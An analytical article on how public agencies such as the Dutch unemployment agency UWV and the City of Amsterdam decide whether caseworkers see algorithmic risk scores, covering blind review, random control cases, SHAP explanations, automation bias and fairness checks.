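# Hiding model scores from caseworkers who review algorithm-selected cases

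## How a model selects cases and what a caseworker can be shown

Public agencies receive more claims, reports and tax returns than their staff can read. Many of them use statistical models for case selection, choosing the files that a caseworker will examine. The caseworker may be a benefit officer, a call screener at a child-protection hotline or an investigator. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, Dutch ministers described uses ranging from offering services to detecting error and fraud. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, asked Dutch public service bodies whether they had such tools. Of the fifty that answered, 22% said yes and 10% did not know.

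Agencies differ in how much of the model's output they show caseworkers. Some provide only the case file. Others add the score, a single number the model gives the case, and a few also include the reasons for the score.

### From data to decision

The Dutch unemployment agency, UWV, runs a model that looks for benefit recipients who may need help applying for work. *Job search scan WW*, UWV's entry in the national algorithm register, describes the process. The model uses data such as how often a person applies for vacancies, the number of hours between applications and how much of the benefit period remains. It compares these with other clients' data and produces a score. If the score indicates a need for support, an employee looks at the person's work history, education and applications. UWV invites the person to an interview only if the employee also thinks help would be useful.

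Other systems follow the same sequence, though the details vary. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, as Lighthouse Reports (2023) described it, turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Agencies differ more in how they use the scores to select files. An agency that uses a threshold selects every file that scores at or above a fixed number, however many there are. With a ranking, staff start at the highest score and work down until they run out of time, so the effective cut-off moves with staffing. France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses a ranking. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) notes that the more checks the fund's offices carry out, the further down the list they go.

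Selection comes before any decision about the person, and each has its own consequences. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies a model to requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a published transparency record, the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines the advance. A refusal does not settle the claim for Universal Credit itself. Even when the employee approves a high-risk request, the median payment delay is one day longer than for an automatic approval.

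The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looks at those consequences to decide what the law requires. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids, in principle, fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority accepts that selecting a tax return for manual checking is a "decision" in the wide sense of that article, but one that does not change the taxpayer's legal position. Extra questions and routine checks do not normally have a significant effect, but an unannounced home visit triggered by the selection alone may, and so may selection year after year.

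### An invented case

In an invented example, a model scores a claim for housing benefit by adding up points. Every claim starts at 10. This claimant reported a change of income late, which adds 25, and has a short job history, which adds 15. The documents are complete, which takes off 8. The score is 10 + 25 + 15 − 8 = 42, which is above the threshold of 40, so the claim goes to a caseworker.

Each of the three adjustments is a per-feature score, the amount by which one piece of data raised or lowered the total. These scores make it possible to work out what the total would have been if the data had been different. Suppose the claimant posted the form on time but the agency's mail room registered it three weeks late. Without the 25 points for lateness, the score would be 17, far below the threshold, so the claim was selected because of the agency's clerical error.

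Real models can be nearly this simple. CNAF uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Its statisticians fitted the model to 12,000 files that the offices had drawn at random and checked. CNAF publishes the weights as odds ratios, factors that multiply the odds of such an overpayment. In the version for periods before the agency began pre-filling income declarations, the factor is 1.3 for a partner without work and 1.5 for a child over 19. Other things equal, a household with both has 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 times the odds of a household with neither. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, 0.26 + 0.41 = 0.67, so the logarithms can be added like the points in the housing claim. A factor below 1, such as the 0.3 for a file under professional guardianship,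 has a negative logarithm and lowers the total, like the 8 points for complete documents.

Such weights describe groups. Claimants who report late may have more errors in their claims on average, but the caseworker still has to find out whether a particular claimant's claim has errors.

### Five levels of disclosure

An agency can show the caseworker more or less of that calculation.

| Level | What the caseworker sees for the invented claim |
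|---|---|
| Unmarked file | The claim and its documents |
| Flag | "Selected by the model" |
| Rank or colour label | "188th of 200", or an amber marker |
| Score | "42; threshold 40" |
| Per-feature scores | "Base 10; late reporting +25; short job history +15; complete documents −8; total 42" |

An **unmarked file** allows blind review, in which the caseworker examines a selected case without knowing why it was selected or whether a model selected it. DWP reviews advances this way. It gives its employees no risk rating, does not tell them that the model made the referral, and mixes in control cases. The caseworker can therefore infer almost nothing about the housing claim's risk from its arrival. They may still compare the postmark with the registration date and correct the mail room's mistake, but they cannot know that the mistake caused the selection, so they have no reason to report it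 as a fault in the model's data. Whoever holds the scores has to find the model's errors. DWP compares outcomes for the model's referrals and the control cases, and reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample.

A **flag** shows the caseworker only that a claim was selected because its score reached 40, so a claim at 42 looks the same as one at 95. Over some months a caseworker might notice that most flagged claims are in order, which means that the hit rate (the share of examined cases in which the problem turns up) is low. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because if one claim in fifty contains the problem, a model with a hit rate of 10% finds it five times as often as random selection would. To judge the model, the caseworker needs results from unselected files.

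With a **rank or colour label**, the caseworker can also infer how the claim compares with the rest of the pile. CNAF's inspectors work from a list in descending order of score, though they may depart from it, for instance to plan an efficient route for home visits. Someone who works through such a list can notice that the order is wrong if the top files keep turning out clean while files lower down contain errors. A rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are. A claim with 42 points could be in 188th place whether the first claim has 95 points or 44.

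The **score** shows how far a claim is from the threshold. A caseworker who sees a score of 42 against a threshold of 40 knows that the claim only just qualified and can give the selection little weight. They also need to know the scale, since 42 points does not mean a 42% chance. Another UWV tool, the questionnaire-based *Job scout* for newly unemployed people, avoids this confusion because its score is the likelihood of finding work within a year. The employee sees the score, and a client below 50% gets an earlier interview. An employee who sees 30% for a client with a signed contract can tell that the estimate is off, but can't tell from the score which input is responsible.

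Only **per-feature scores** lead the caseworker to the source of the error. In the housing claim, the caseworker would see the 25 points and could trace them to the registration date and then to the mail room. Per-feature scores also reveal features that perhaps should not be in the model. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile that scored vocational students higher than students at universities of applied sciences, and students at research universities lowest of the three. Ministers later told the Tweede Kamer that an internal investigation had found too weak a statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant. A caseworker with per-feature scores could have seen that education raised a student's score and asked why, but establishing that the link was weak took data on many students.

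When a model does not simply add points, an agency needs an extra method to divide the score among the features. The City of Amsterdam's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* describes a tool, no longer in use, in which the city did this with a method called SHAP.

Caseworkers cannot detect some errors no matter how much information they are shown. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, points to disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in fairness analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools. DWP considers concerns about discrimination minimal. A caseworker reviewing a single file cannot tell who is right, because over-selection of a group is visible only in totals across many cases.

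### Anchoring and automation bias

If showing caseworkers more information exposes more errors, the argument for hiding scores has to rest on how the information affects caseworkers. Two effects matter, and people often confuse them.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number or impression on a later judgement, even when the person judging tries to ignore it. Imagine two caseworkers who read the same file for signs of undeclared income. One sees only the file and puts the chance at one in five. The other first sees a score of 85 out of 100, decides to ignore it, reads every page and still puts the chance at one in two. The order matters because a score cannot influence a judgement that the caseworker has already written down. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment that varied this order. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation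 together with the question, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it.

Automation bias is a failure of checking in which a person accepts a system's output with too little scrutiny or misses what the system did not point out. In the housing claim, a caseworker who sees "late reporting +25" and writes "claimant reported late" without looking at the postmark has accepted the output. A caseworker who skims a green-labelled file and overlooks a second address on a bank statement has missed something because the system did not flag it. Giving caseworkers time and instructing them to open the documents should help against automation bias, but would probably do less for the caseworker who read every page and still ended up at one in two.

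Listing the reasons for a selection also carries a risk, because caseworkers may check only what is on the list. The caseworker with the housing claim might look up the reporting date, call the last employer and close the file, when the real problem is a partner who moved in last spring. The model has no feature for that, so none of the listed reasons would lead there, and a caseworker with an unmarked file might have had a better chance of finding it. Checking only the listed reasons can also hurt claimants. CNAF's model predicts only overpayments, but underpayments, which its offices owe to claimants, make up a quarter of the money the offices correct across all their checks. An inspector who searched only for what the model predicts would leave those underpayments uncorrected. CNAF's checking protocol guards against this by covering every point an inspector can check, whatever the reason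 for the selection.

### Two aims that conflict

Agencies want the caseworker's judgement to be independent of the model. UWV says it hides the job search score so that employees are not influenced when deciding whether to offer support. Agencies and the law also call for caseworkers who can question the model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens holds that an official who reviews an automated selection before it has consequences must be able to judge whether the selection was justified, and so must know how the selection rule works. In its tax example, the official at least checks whether the assumption behind the selection holds for the tax return under review. An official with an unmarked file does not know which assumption to check.

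As a partial solution, an agency can teach staff how the model works in general while withholding the result for each file. The caseworker then understands the rule but cannot check how it was applied to this claimant, which is where the mail room's error occurred.

The legal argument contains the same tension. Drouen and colleagues report F. Çapkurt's objection that the authority's opinion stresses what the official knows about the profiling, whereas the EU's Court of Justice stresses how far the profiling influences what the official does. Showing officials more would help them understand the profiling, but could also increase its influence on them. Many of the agencies that the researchers interviewed said that selection does not change how staff treat a file, but the researchers did not test this in practice. If the agencies are right, hiding the score gains them little, since there is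 no influence to remove. Hiding it may also make investigations less well targeted. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that workers with access to algorithmic information targeted their investigations better.

### Four audiences

An agency can hide a score from the caseworker and still disclose it to others. The caseworker needs information, if at all, while examining the file. The person selected needs enough to understand and contest what happened, especially once there is a decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the agency must give the reason for selection by the time it announces that decision, though the explanation can be more abstract where detail would undermine enforcement. An agency can meet that deadline after a blind review, but someone other than the caseworker has to supply the reason.

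Secrecy towards claimants also has a different purpose. UWV has a tool that ranks reports of possible rule-breaking, and in *Risk-oriented prioritisation* (2025) it withholds some of the data involved so that nobody can influence the outcome. This concern about people gaming the system gives no reason to keep anything from staff.

An auditor needs all the scores and results, because group disparities and poor hit rates appear only in the full set. France's Court of Auditors examines whether the random sample behind CNAF's model is representative. CNAF also plans to give its ethics committee figures on how far the score determines which files inspectors check.

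A court has to be able to test whether the selection was lawful, so the Dutch authority rules out selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly examine, and gives the weights in a neural network as an example. How much a court should see is in dispute in France. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group in litigation against CNAF, told the court that the fund was still defending the secrecy of its source code in a brief of 20 January 2026, five days after publishing a new version of the algorithm on its website.

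## The Dutch unemployment agency: hidden scores and randomly added cases

UWV withholds the score of its job search scan from employees. It also adds randomly chosen people the model did not select to the same pile, without marking them. It uses this method, called random addition, in a scan for people who lost their jobs through their own doing as well. Random addition hides less from employees than UWV's descriptions suggest, but it can also be used to check the model, which those descriptions don't mention.

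### Two scans

The job search scan is a service tool that has been in use since July 2022. Ministerie van SZW's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), a letter from the social affairs minister to parliament, says the scan is meant to find benefit recipients who may be applying for jobs ineffectively, perhaps without realising it. UWV first uses administrative data, such as whether someone still receives a benefit and whether they are exempt from applying for work, to find clients who might be eligible for support. It then looks at how those clients search for work, including how many employers they call, how many networking meetings and first interviews they have, and how many different organisations they are in contact with.

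Specialised staff check the scan's results every week, and the consultancy KPMG carried out an external audit in 2022, according to the February 2025 text of the register entry. UWV revised the entry a year later.

The second tool is for enforcement. UWV's *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment* describes a model that has screened new unemployment benefit applications for the risk of culpable unemployment since August 2022. Under the minister's definition, people are culpably unemployed if they ended their job, or asked for it to end, when they could reasonably have been expected to stay. Someone who resigns from a steady job out of boredom, for example, is culpably unemployed and has no right to the benefit. The scan uses data on earlier benefits, employment history and the current application, including how long the person's longest job lasted and whether UWV has found them culpably unemployed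 before. UWV's *Beslisnotitie projectplan robuust risicoscan platform*, an internal planning note, describes the platform that passes the scan's signals to the benefits division, where an employee examines the application and decides.

The risk scan's entry doesn't state whether employees see a score. Presumably they don't, because a score would reveal which files the scan had picked, and UWV says employees don't know that.

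The consequences of a mistake differ a good deal between the two scans. If the job search scan wrongly selects someone, an employee looks at a file and probably takes no further action. An applicant wrongly selected by the risk scan goes through an extensive examination that other applicants are spared, just after losing their income.

### What adding 30% does to the pile

Both entries give the size of the random addition as 30%. This could mean that random files make up 30% of the finished pile, or that UWV adds 30 of them for every 100 the model selects. The second reading fits the wording slightly better, but the register's English entries are machine translations, and sometimes poor ones. For example, the risk scan's entry describes UWV as checking that applicants "did not become unemployed through no fault of your own", which is the opposite of what it checks.

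The expected hit rate is similar whether random files make up 30% of the pile or UWV adds 30 of them to every 100 the model selects. Suppose, with invented rates, that employees find a problem in 20% of the selected files and 5% of the random ones. In the first case, the expected hit rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%. In the second, the pile has 130 files with 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 expected hits, or about 16.5%.

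An employee who knows the design therefore cannot tell where any single file came from, but can infer that a file in the pile is more likely to contain a problem than one picked at random from outside the model's selection. The chance is 15.5% for a file in the pile and 5% for a random one. Without any random files, the pile's rate would be 20%. Adding them reduces the gap between the pile's rate and the random rate from 15 percentage points to 10.5. This 30% reduction equals the share of random files, and the two would be equal whatever the rates were. The pile's rate would be 12.5% if half the files were random and 10% if two thirds were, and it would fall to 5% only if the model selected none of them.

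Together, hidden scores and random addition give employees the same starting expectation for every file. If employees could see the scores, they might expect a 60% chance of a problem in one file and 12% in the next. Here they start at 15.5% for both, and any difference between the files has to come from what they read. That 15.5% is still not what they would expect of a file they came across by chance.

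Adding random cases may also have a psychological benefit that the percentages don't measure. An employee who believes the model selected every file may keep searching a clean one, assuming it was flagged for a reason. If employees know that some files were added at random, they have an innocent explanation for a clean file and can close it. UWV seems to mean this when it writes that the random applications help employees "remain critical". This is plausible, but the entry gives no figures for it.

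### A check on the model

UWV presents adding random cases only as a way to avoid influencing employees. The agency could also use those cases to estimate how common the problem is among people the model does not select, and so how much the model misses.

Take a pile of 1,000 files at the invented rates, with 700 selected by the model and 300 random. Employees find 140 problems among the selected files and 15 among the random ones. The model's hit rate is four times the random rate. Fifteen hits is a small number, though, and another draw of 300 files might have produced 10 or 20. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

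5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) = 5% ± 2.5%,

so the true rate among the unselected is probably somewhere between 2.5% and 7.5%.

That uncertainty grows when the agency applies the estimate to everyone the model left unselected. If there are 10,000 such people, the best estimate is that 500 of them have the problem, but the number could be anywhere from 250 to 750. The model found 140 cases, or about 22% of the estimated total of 640, though the share could range from about 16% to 36%. An agency that examined only the model's selections would know the model's hit rate of 20%, but could not estimate how many cases the model missed.

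The estimate of missed cases also depends on where the random files come from. For the job search scan, UWV adds clients whom the algorithm did not choose, so their hit rate measures what the model misses. The entry for the risk scan refers to randomly selected applications, which may mean a draw from all applications, including some the model would have picked anyway. In that case, 5% is the base rate among all applicants. The 10,700 applicants would then include 535 problem cases, and since the model found 140, it would have missed 395 instead of 500.

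Hiding the origin of the files makes the comparison fair. A worthless model would select files that contain a problem exactly as often as random files do, say 10% of the time. If employees could see which files the model had selected, they might read those carefully and find 90% of the problems, but skim the random files and find 60%. The hit rates would then be 9% and 6%, and the model would look one and a half times as good as chance only because employees had read its files more carefully. Employees who can't tell the two kinds of file apart can't produce this effect, or at least not deliberately. This seems to me the stronger argument for unmarked files, and it holds even if scores don't sway employees in the way UWV fears.

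The British Department for Work and Pensions reviews benefit advances blind, in a design close to UWV's. It already uses its control cases for such a comparison and publishes the result, a roughly threefold advantage over random selection. UWV's two register entries contain no such figure, and the enforcement section of its annual report for 2025 gives the number of violations and fines but no hit rate for either scan. If the risk scan had the same advantage and random files made up 30% of the pile, a file in the pile would be 2.4 times as likely to contain a problem as a randomly selected one.

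### The people examined by chance

In the invented pile, 285 of the 300 people added at random had nothing wrong with their files. The model wrongly selected another 560, so about a third of the people UWV examined without finding a problem had been added at random. The random additions also reduced the number of problems UWV found. If the model had selected those 300 cases too, at the same 20% hit rate, UWV would have found 200 problems instead of 155. The real loss would be smaller than 45, because the next 300 files would have had lower scores than the first 700.

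Ministerie van SZW defended the enforcement scans to parliament by arguing that they are more effective than sample checks and spare the great majority of recipients an unnecessary check. Adding random cases reintroduces a sample check, which is in tension with that defence. I think adding them is still defensible, because without some random cases nobody could show that the scan is better than a sample. But the burden of these checks needs its own justification, which depends on the purpose the random cases serve.

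The precision of the measurement depends on the number of random files, while hiding where files came from depends on their share of the pile. Three hundred random files give the interval of 2.5% to 7.5%, and 1,200 would halve its width, regardless of the pile's size. An agency with a pile of 10,000 and a fixed share of 30% examines 3,000 people at random, which narrows the interval to roughly 4.2% to 5.8%. If 1,200 files would have been precise enough, the agency is examining the other 1,800 people only to keep employees from knowing which files are random. UWV's entries state the share but not the number, so an outsider cannot tell which purpose determines how many people are examined at random.

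The burden of being added at random depends on the scan. In the job search scan, a client may never notice, since UWV invites them only if the employee thinks help would be useful. Some clients may benefit, if the employee spots a need that the model missed. In the risk scan, applicants can't benefit, because the best outcome for them is that the employee finds nothing.

### What the file gives away

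The mixing works only if a random file looks like a selected one, and there are several reasons why it might not.

The job search scan first sets aside clients who are not candidates for support, then compares how the others search for work. If UWV drew its random additions from all benefit recipients, some would be exempt from applying for work, and an employee would immediately recognise them as random. The additions therefore have to pass the same first step to be convincing. The entry describes them only as clients on unemployment benefit whom the algorithm did not choose.

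The other problem is that employees can see much of the data the model used. In the risk scan, one input is whether the applicant has been culpably unemployed before. Suppose this applies to 40% of the selected files and 5% of the random ones (again invented figures). In the pile of 1,000, that makes 280 selected files and 15 random ones. An employee who finds earlier culpable unemployment in a file can then be 95% sure that the model selected it, compared with 70% before opening it. If there is no such finding, the probability falls to 60%. With two or three such features, an experienced employee could sort much of the pile correctly.

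UWV doesn't publish the full list of features, to prevent applicants from influencing the outcome. The entry does not say how much of the list employees know. If they know little, they will guess, and some will guess wrongly and be suspicious of a random file because it has the features they think the model uses. Without the full list, outsiders also can't work out how recognisable the selected files are.

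Guessing may matter less than it seems, however. An employee may be right to consider an earlier finding of culpable unemployment, whether or not a model did so first. The same applies to the job search scan, where employees read some of the same information that the model uses. Hiding the score leaves employees with these facts but not the model's weighting of them, which might, for example, count long gaps between applications more heavily than a lack of networking meetings. Employees also lose some information that is hard to see by eye, such as the average number of hours between activities.

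### Scores that employees do see

UWV does not always hide scores from employees. They see the *Job scout*'s score, for example. UWV's register entry *Customisation scan* describes another tool, the Maatwerkscan, which estimated the risk that someone would need social assistance, the last-resort benefit, after their unemployment benefit ran out. Employees could always offer more help "even if the Maatwerkscan gives a low score", which suggests that they knew the score, though the entry does not say so explicitly. The overview page of UWV's register entries, *Employee Insurance Agency*, lists the Maatwerkscan as out of use since its last change in April 2026 and the other three tools as in use.

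| Tool | What it estimates | Score visible to employees | Random additions | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job search scan | Need for help with applying | No | 30% | In use |
| Risk scan | Risk of culpable unemployment | Not stated, presumably no | 30% | In use |
| Job scout | Chance of work within a year | Yes | None mentioned | In use |
| Customisation scan | Risk of needing social assistance | Apparently | None mentioned | Out of use |

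UWV does not explain why it treats the tools differently. The job search scan and the *Job scout* both lead to an offer of help, so stakes alone can't be the reason. The difference may be in what the employee has to decide. With the job search scan, the employee decides whether the client needs support, which is also what the model assesses, so a score would provide a ready-made answer. The *Job scout*'s score helps determine how soon the interview takes place, but not what the client needs, which the employee and the client work out together at the interview.

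The *Job scout* also has a safeguard that depends on employees seeing the score. UWV says that employees always discuss with clients whether the results are correct and share the score itself if necessary, and that clients can correct a mistake or fill in the questionnaire again at any time. If someone ticked the wrong box about working hours, the client is most likely to notice. With the job search scan, the employee has no result to discuss. A client who forgot to record half of their applications may be invited to a conversation because of it. The gap will probably come up there, but neither the client nor the employee will know that it led to the invitation.

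Employees could easily have misread the *Customisation scan* score. UWV recalculated it every week, partly from the number of months of benefit remaining, so everyone's risk score rose over time. An employee who saw a client's score rise might have concluded that the client's situation was getting worse, when the client simply had fewer months of benefit left. Either hiding the score or adding a sentence of explanation next to it would have prevented that misunderstanding.

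### Unequal treatment by the model and by employees

Neither hidden scores nor random files guarantee that the model selects fairly. UWV says its two scans do not use origin, gender or age, but this protects less than it seems to, because other data can stand in for those characteristics. For instance, the number of contacts a person can call on may differ between people who grew up in the country and people who arrived recently. The Dutch trade publication Computable, reporting on a study by CPB, the government's bureau for economic policy analysis, wrote that leaving information out of a selection algorithm does not always have the desired effect. CPB found that an agency can get a representative selection by specifying in advance what share each group should have.

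To check for such differences, an agency needs to know who belongs to which group, and UWV is reluctant to hold that information. In 2025, CPB worked with UWV and the national statistics office, CBS, to develop a tool for this check, the Selectiviteitsscan. Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, describes how the tool links UWV's data on benefit recipients to CBS's records, which include migration background and gender. The linked data show whether selection differs between groups, but UWV never sees the sensitive characteristics.

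The developers tested the tool on the job search scan. The tool also covers inequalities that arise when employees make the selection. The ministry's annex gives no results for either. According to the annex, the tool is valuable and CPB wants the whole government to be able to use it.

Both stages need checking because one can hide the effect of the other. Suppose the model selects 100 out of 1,000 people in group A and 80 out of 1,000 in group B. Employees then invite 50 of those selected from group A and 60 from group B. An audit of the model would correctly find that it selects group A more often, while a count of invitations would correctly show that group B gets more help. Hidden scores make the source of this reversal easier to identify, because employees could not have been reacting to the scores. Random files help further, since the model played no part in selecting those people,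 but 300 files would be far too few. If 30 of them belonged to people from a particular minority, a 5% hit rate would give an expected 1.5 hits.

Recent reporting suggests that the second stage deserves attention. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026), a joint investigation with the newspaper AD, describes an internal analysis from December 2025 in which people with non-Dutch surnames were fined more often, and more heavily on average, than people with Dutch surnames. The analysts said the results differed from what one might expect and recommended further research. UWV says the analysis was not scientific and allows no firm conclusions. The analysis also concerns fines imposed by the enforcement department, and nobody outside knows exactly which files the analysts compared, so it is not evidence about either scan. But it does show a limit of blind review,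 since employees who don't see the score can still see the surname.

The register entries offer only an assurance about whether UWV's design changes employees' judgements. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) is more cautious and agrees with Drouen and colleagues that more research is needed on how risk selection affects the way staff handle files. Following a parliamentary motion on blind review, it has added a recommendation for such research to the government's guidance on algorithms.

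UWV can test its model by comparing the selected files with the random ones, but this comparison can't show whether hiding the selection makes a difference, however many files employees review. For that, some employees would need to know which files the scan had picked. UWV could give this information to a randomly chosen half of its employees, have both halves review the same files, and compare how often each half finds a problem. A difference would show that the information influences employees. To find out which half judged the files better, UWV would also have to review the files they disagreed on.

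## Amsterdam: showing staff the reasons for a selection

UWV hides scores so that employees judge each file for themselves. Amsterdam also wanted considered judgements, but tried to get them by showing enforcement staff what had raised or lowered the scores from its model for illegal holiday rentals. The city also built a welfare model, Smart Check, whose scores are easy to break down, although it is much less certain that caseworkers saw the breakdown. Neither model is still in use.

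### The holiday-rental model

Amsterdammers may let their homes to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to at most four people at a time, and must notify the city. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports a suspected breach, enforcement staff investigate. From July 2022, a model helped them choose which reports to investigate first. According to the City of Amsterdam, the model calculated a score only when a new report came in, so an address never came under suspicion because of the model alone.

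The model was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the home has a registered occupant or more than three rooms. The same questions place a new report in a small group of similar past cases, and the share of violations in that group is the tree's estimate. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the data, so the questions differ between trees, and averaging reduces the effect of any one tree's errors. Amsterdam used five years of reports and case records, together with population and building registers. The city also studied how many layers of questions the trees needed, because trees with too many layers fit past cases closely but predict new ones poorly.

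Nobody can tell why a case got its score by reading a large number of trees. Late reporting always added 25 points in the invented housing claim, but in a forest the effect of a missing occupant depends on the answers to the other questions, so there is no fixed number to look up. Amsterdam therefore used SHAP, which calculates a score for each feature after the model has produced its result.

### How SHAP divides a score

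Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forest has only two features and the average score over all reports is 20%. A new report concerns an address with an earlier case against it and no registered occupant.

| Features included in the calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Earlier case only | 30% |
| No registered occupant only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

On their own, the two features add 10 and 20 points. Together they add 50, so 20 points come from the combination and belong to neither feature alone. SHAP divides them by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. If the earlier case comes first, it raises the score from 20% to 30%, and the missing occupant then raises it from 30% to 70%. In the reverse order, the missing occupant adds 20 points and the earlier case adds 30. The averages are

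earlier case: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points,
no registered occupant: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points.

The employee would see a base of 20%, plus 20 and 30 points, for a total of 70%. The per-feature scores always add up to the gap between the average score and the score for this case, as *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) notes when applying SHAP to rent disputes. Two features can be ordered in only two ways, but 15 can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion, so the software uses shortcuts.

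A forest requires a value for every feature, so the software cannot leave one out. Instead, it fills in values from other cases and averages the resulting scores. Those values can come from all cases or only from cases that resemble the one under review. *shapr* (2025) describes software that uses only similar cases, and demonstrates it on a model that predicts daily bicycle hire from seven features, including the temperature and how warm it feels. If the temperature was 25 degrees, it makes little sense to fill in a "feels like" temperature of minus five from another day.

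The choice of which cases to fill in values from can change the reasons an employee sees. Suppose a model uses only whether an address has a registered occupant, and the addresses without one are exactly those that somebody recently moved out of. If a missing occupant raises the score by 50 points, filling in values from all cases attributes all 50 to the missing occupant and none to the recent move. Filling in values from similar cases attributes 25 to each, because either fact implies the other, so the employee would see the recent move as a reason even though the model never used it. The city does not specify in its description which approach it took.

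### What the overview leaves out

In the housing claim, a caseworker could subtract the 25 points for lateness to get the exact score without the mail room's mistake, but SHAP values don't allow this. Suppose the earlier case concerned the flat next door. An employee who subtracts its 20 points from 70% gets 50%, which is too high because the 40% in the table is an average over addresses with and without an earlier case. If one address in ten has one, then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × x = 40%, and x, the correct score for this address, is about 37%. Even after spotting the error, the employee would rank the report too high unless someone corrected the data and ran the model again.

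SHAP values also explain the score, not the violation. An earlier case does not cause illegal letting, but it adds 20 points whether it points to an owner who regularly lets the home illegally or a neighbour who reports every visitor. The link between a feature and violations may also result from how the city inspects. If inspectors had searched harder at addresses without a registered occupant, they would have found more violations there, and a model built from their records would score such addresses higher. The 30 points for having no registered occupant would accurately describe how the model calculated the score, even if the score were wrong.

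### The city's case for showing reasons

Amsterdam argued that an employee who can see what a score is based on can "make a considered decision". For example, an employee who sees an earlier case listed as a reason can quickly find out that it concerned the flat next door.

The overview also suited the work that followed, because its list of reasons gave staff a starting point for what to look for. A supervisor and a project enforcer had to establish through desk research and a visit whether anyone was letting the home illegally, and then discuss the file at length with the colleagues who could move to a decision.

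Dutch administrative law gives agencies a further reason to show staff why a case was selected, because an agency must state the grounds for its decisions. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that this duty can be hard to meet when an agency has to explain an algorithm's result, since statistical reasoning is difficult to turn into legal reasoning. An overview only partly helps, because an entry such as "Earlier case, +20" is a reason to visit an address but not to fine its owner.

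The city recognised that staff might trust the model too much. It wrote work instructions, held a workshop on the opportunities and risks of algorithms, and appointed someone to monitor the model. A monitor can notice patterns that no single employee can see, such as inspectors confirming high scores on paper but finding nobody at the door. The city's description includes no findings by the monitor, no performance figures and no reason for retiring the model, so readers can't tell from it whether the overview improved anyone's judgement. Researchers have tested that question in experiments elsewhere.

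Over-reliance probably mattered less here than it would in a welfare office, because an inspector who finds six tourists in a home has evidence independent of the score. The ranking could still affect what inspectors found. Amsterdam acknowledges that the model substantially influenced the order in which staff handled reports, and holiday guests leave after a few days. If a low score delays a visit until the guests have gone, the inspector finds nothing and the low score appears correct. Hiding the reasons would not have prevented this, because the delay comes from the order of the list.

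### Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each benefit application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center and MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city wanted a welfare model called Smart Check to take over the initial screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

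Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. For the model, it chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature. The software starts with the same number for everyone, then cycles through the features repeatedly, making thousands of small corrections that each use a single feature. The corrections for assets, for instance, add up to a curve that assigns points to any amount of assets. The model adds the points from all the curves and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Some versions also include points for pairs of features.

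Here is an invented application. Everyone starts at −0.9, an earlier benefit adds 0.6, four addresses add 0.8 and the applicant's assets take off 0.2. The total is 0.3, and the standard conversion gives

1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57.

This is just above the city's threshold of 0.56. Suppose two of the four addresses are a registration error, and the correct number, two, adds no points. The total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, well below the threshold. A caseworker who saw the points could establish that the error caused the selection, because the model calculates the score from these points, whereas SHAP reconstructs contributions afterwards.

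### What the staff saw

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry, describes the procedure for the 2023 pilot. Smart Check labelled every application as worth investigating or not. When it labelled one worth investigating, an employee in the enforcement department first checked whether the label was right. If that employee agreed, another investigated and gave an opinion. Someone from the income support department then made the decision, which a colleague reviewed. Applications without the label stayed with income support, whose staff could still refer them to enforcement.

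The first checker must have known the label, since the job was to check it. The entry also mentions training in how to use the model's information, which suggests that staff received something from the model. Neither the entry nor the journalists who examined the system specify whether staff saw the score, the points for each feature or only the label. The city wrote that Smart Check made it possible to explain which data had led to a label, but an agency can use an explainable model and still show its caseworkers only a flag.

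The entry does not mention whether the investigator saw the label, but anyone who received the file knew that a colleague had found it worth investigating. That opinion can influence a reader as a score does, perhaps more strongly, because it comes from an experienced person who has read the documents. If the first checker accepted the label too readily, the investigator might then defer to the checker, and three employees in a row would provide less protection than their number suggests.

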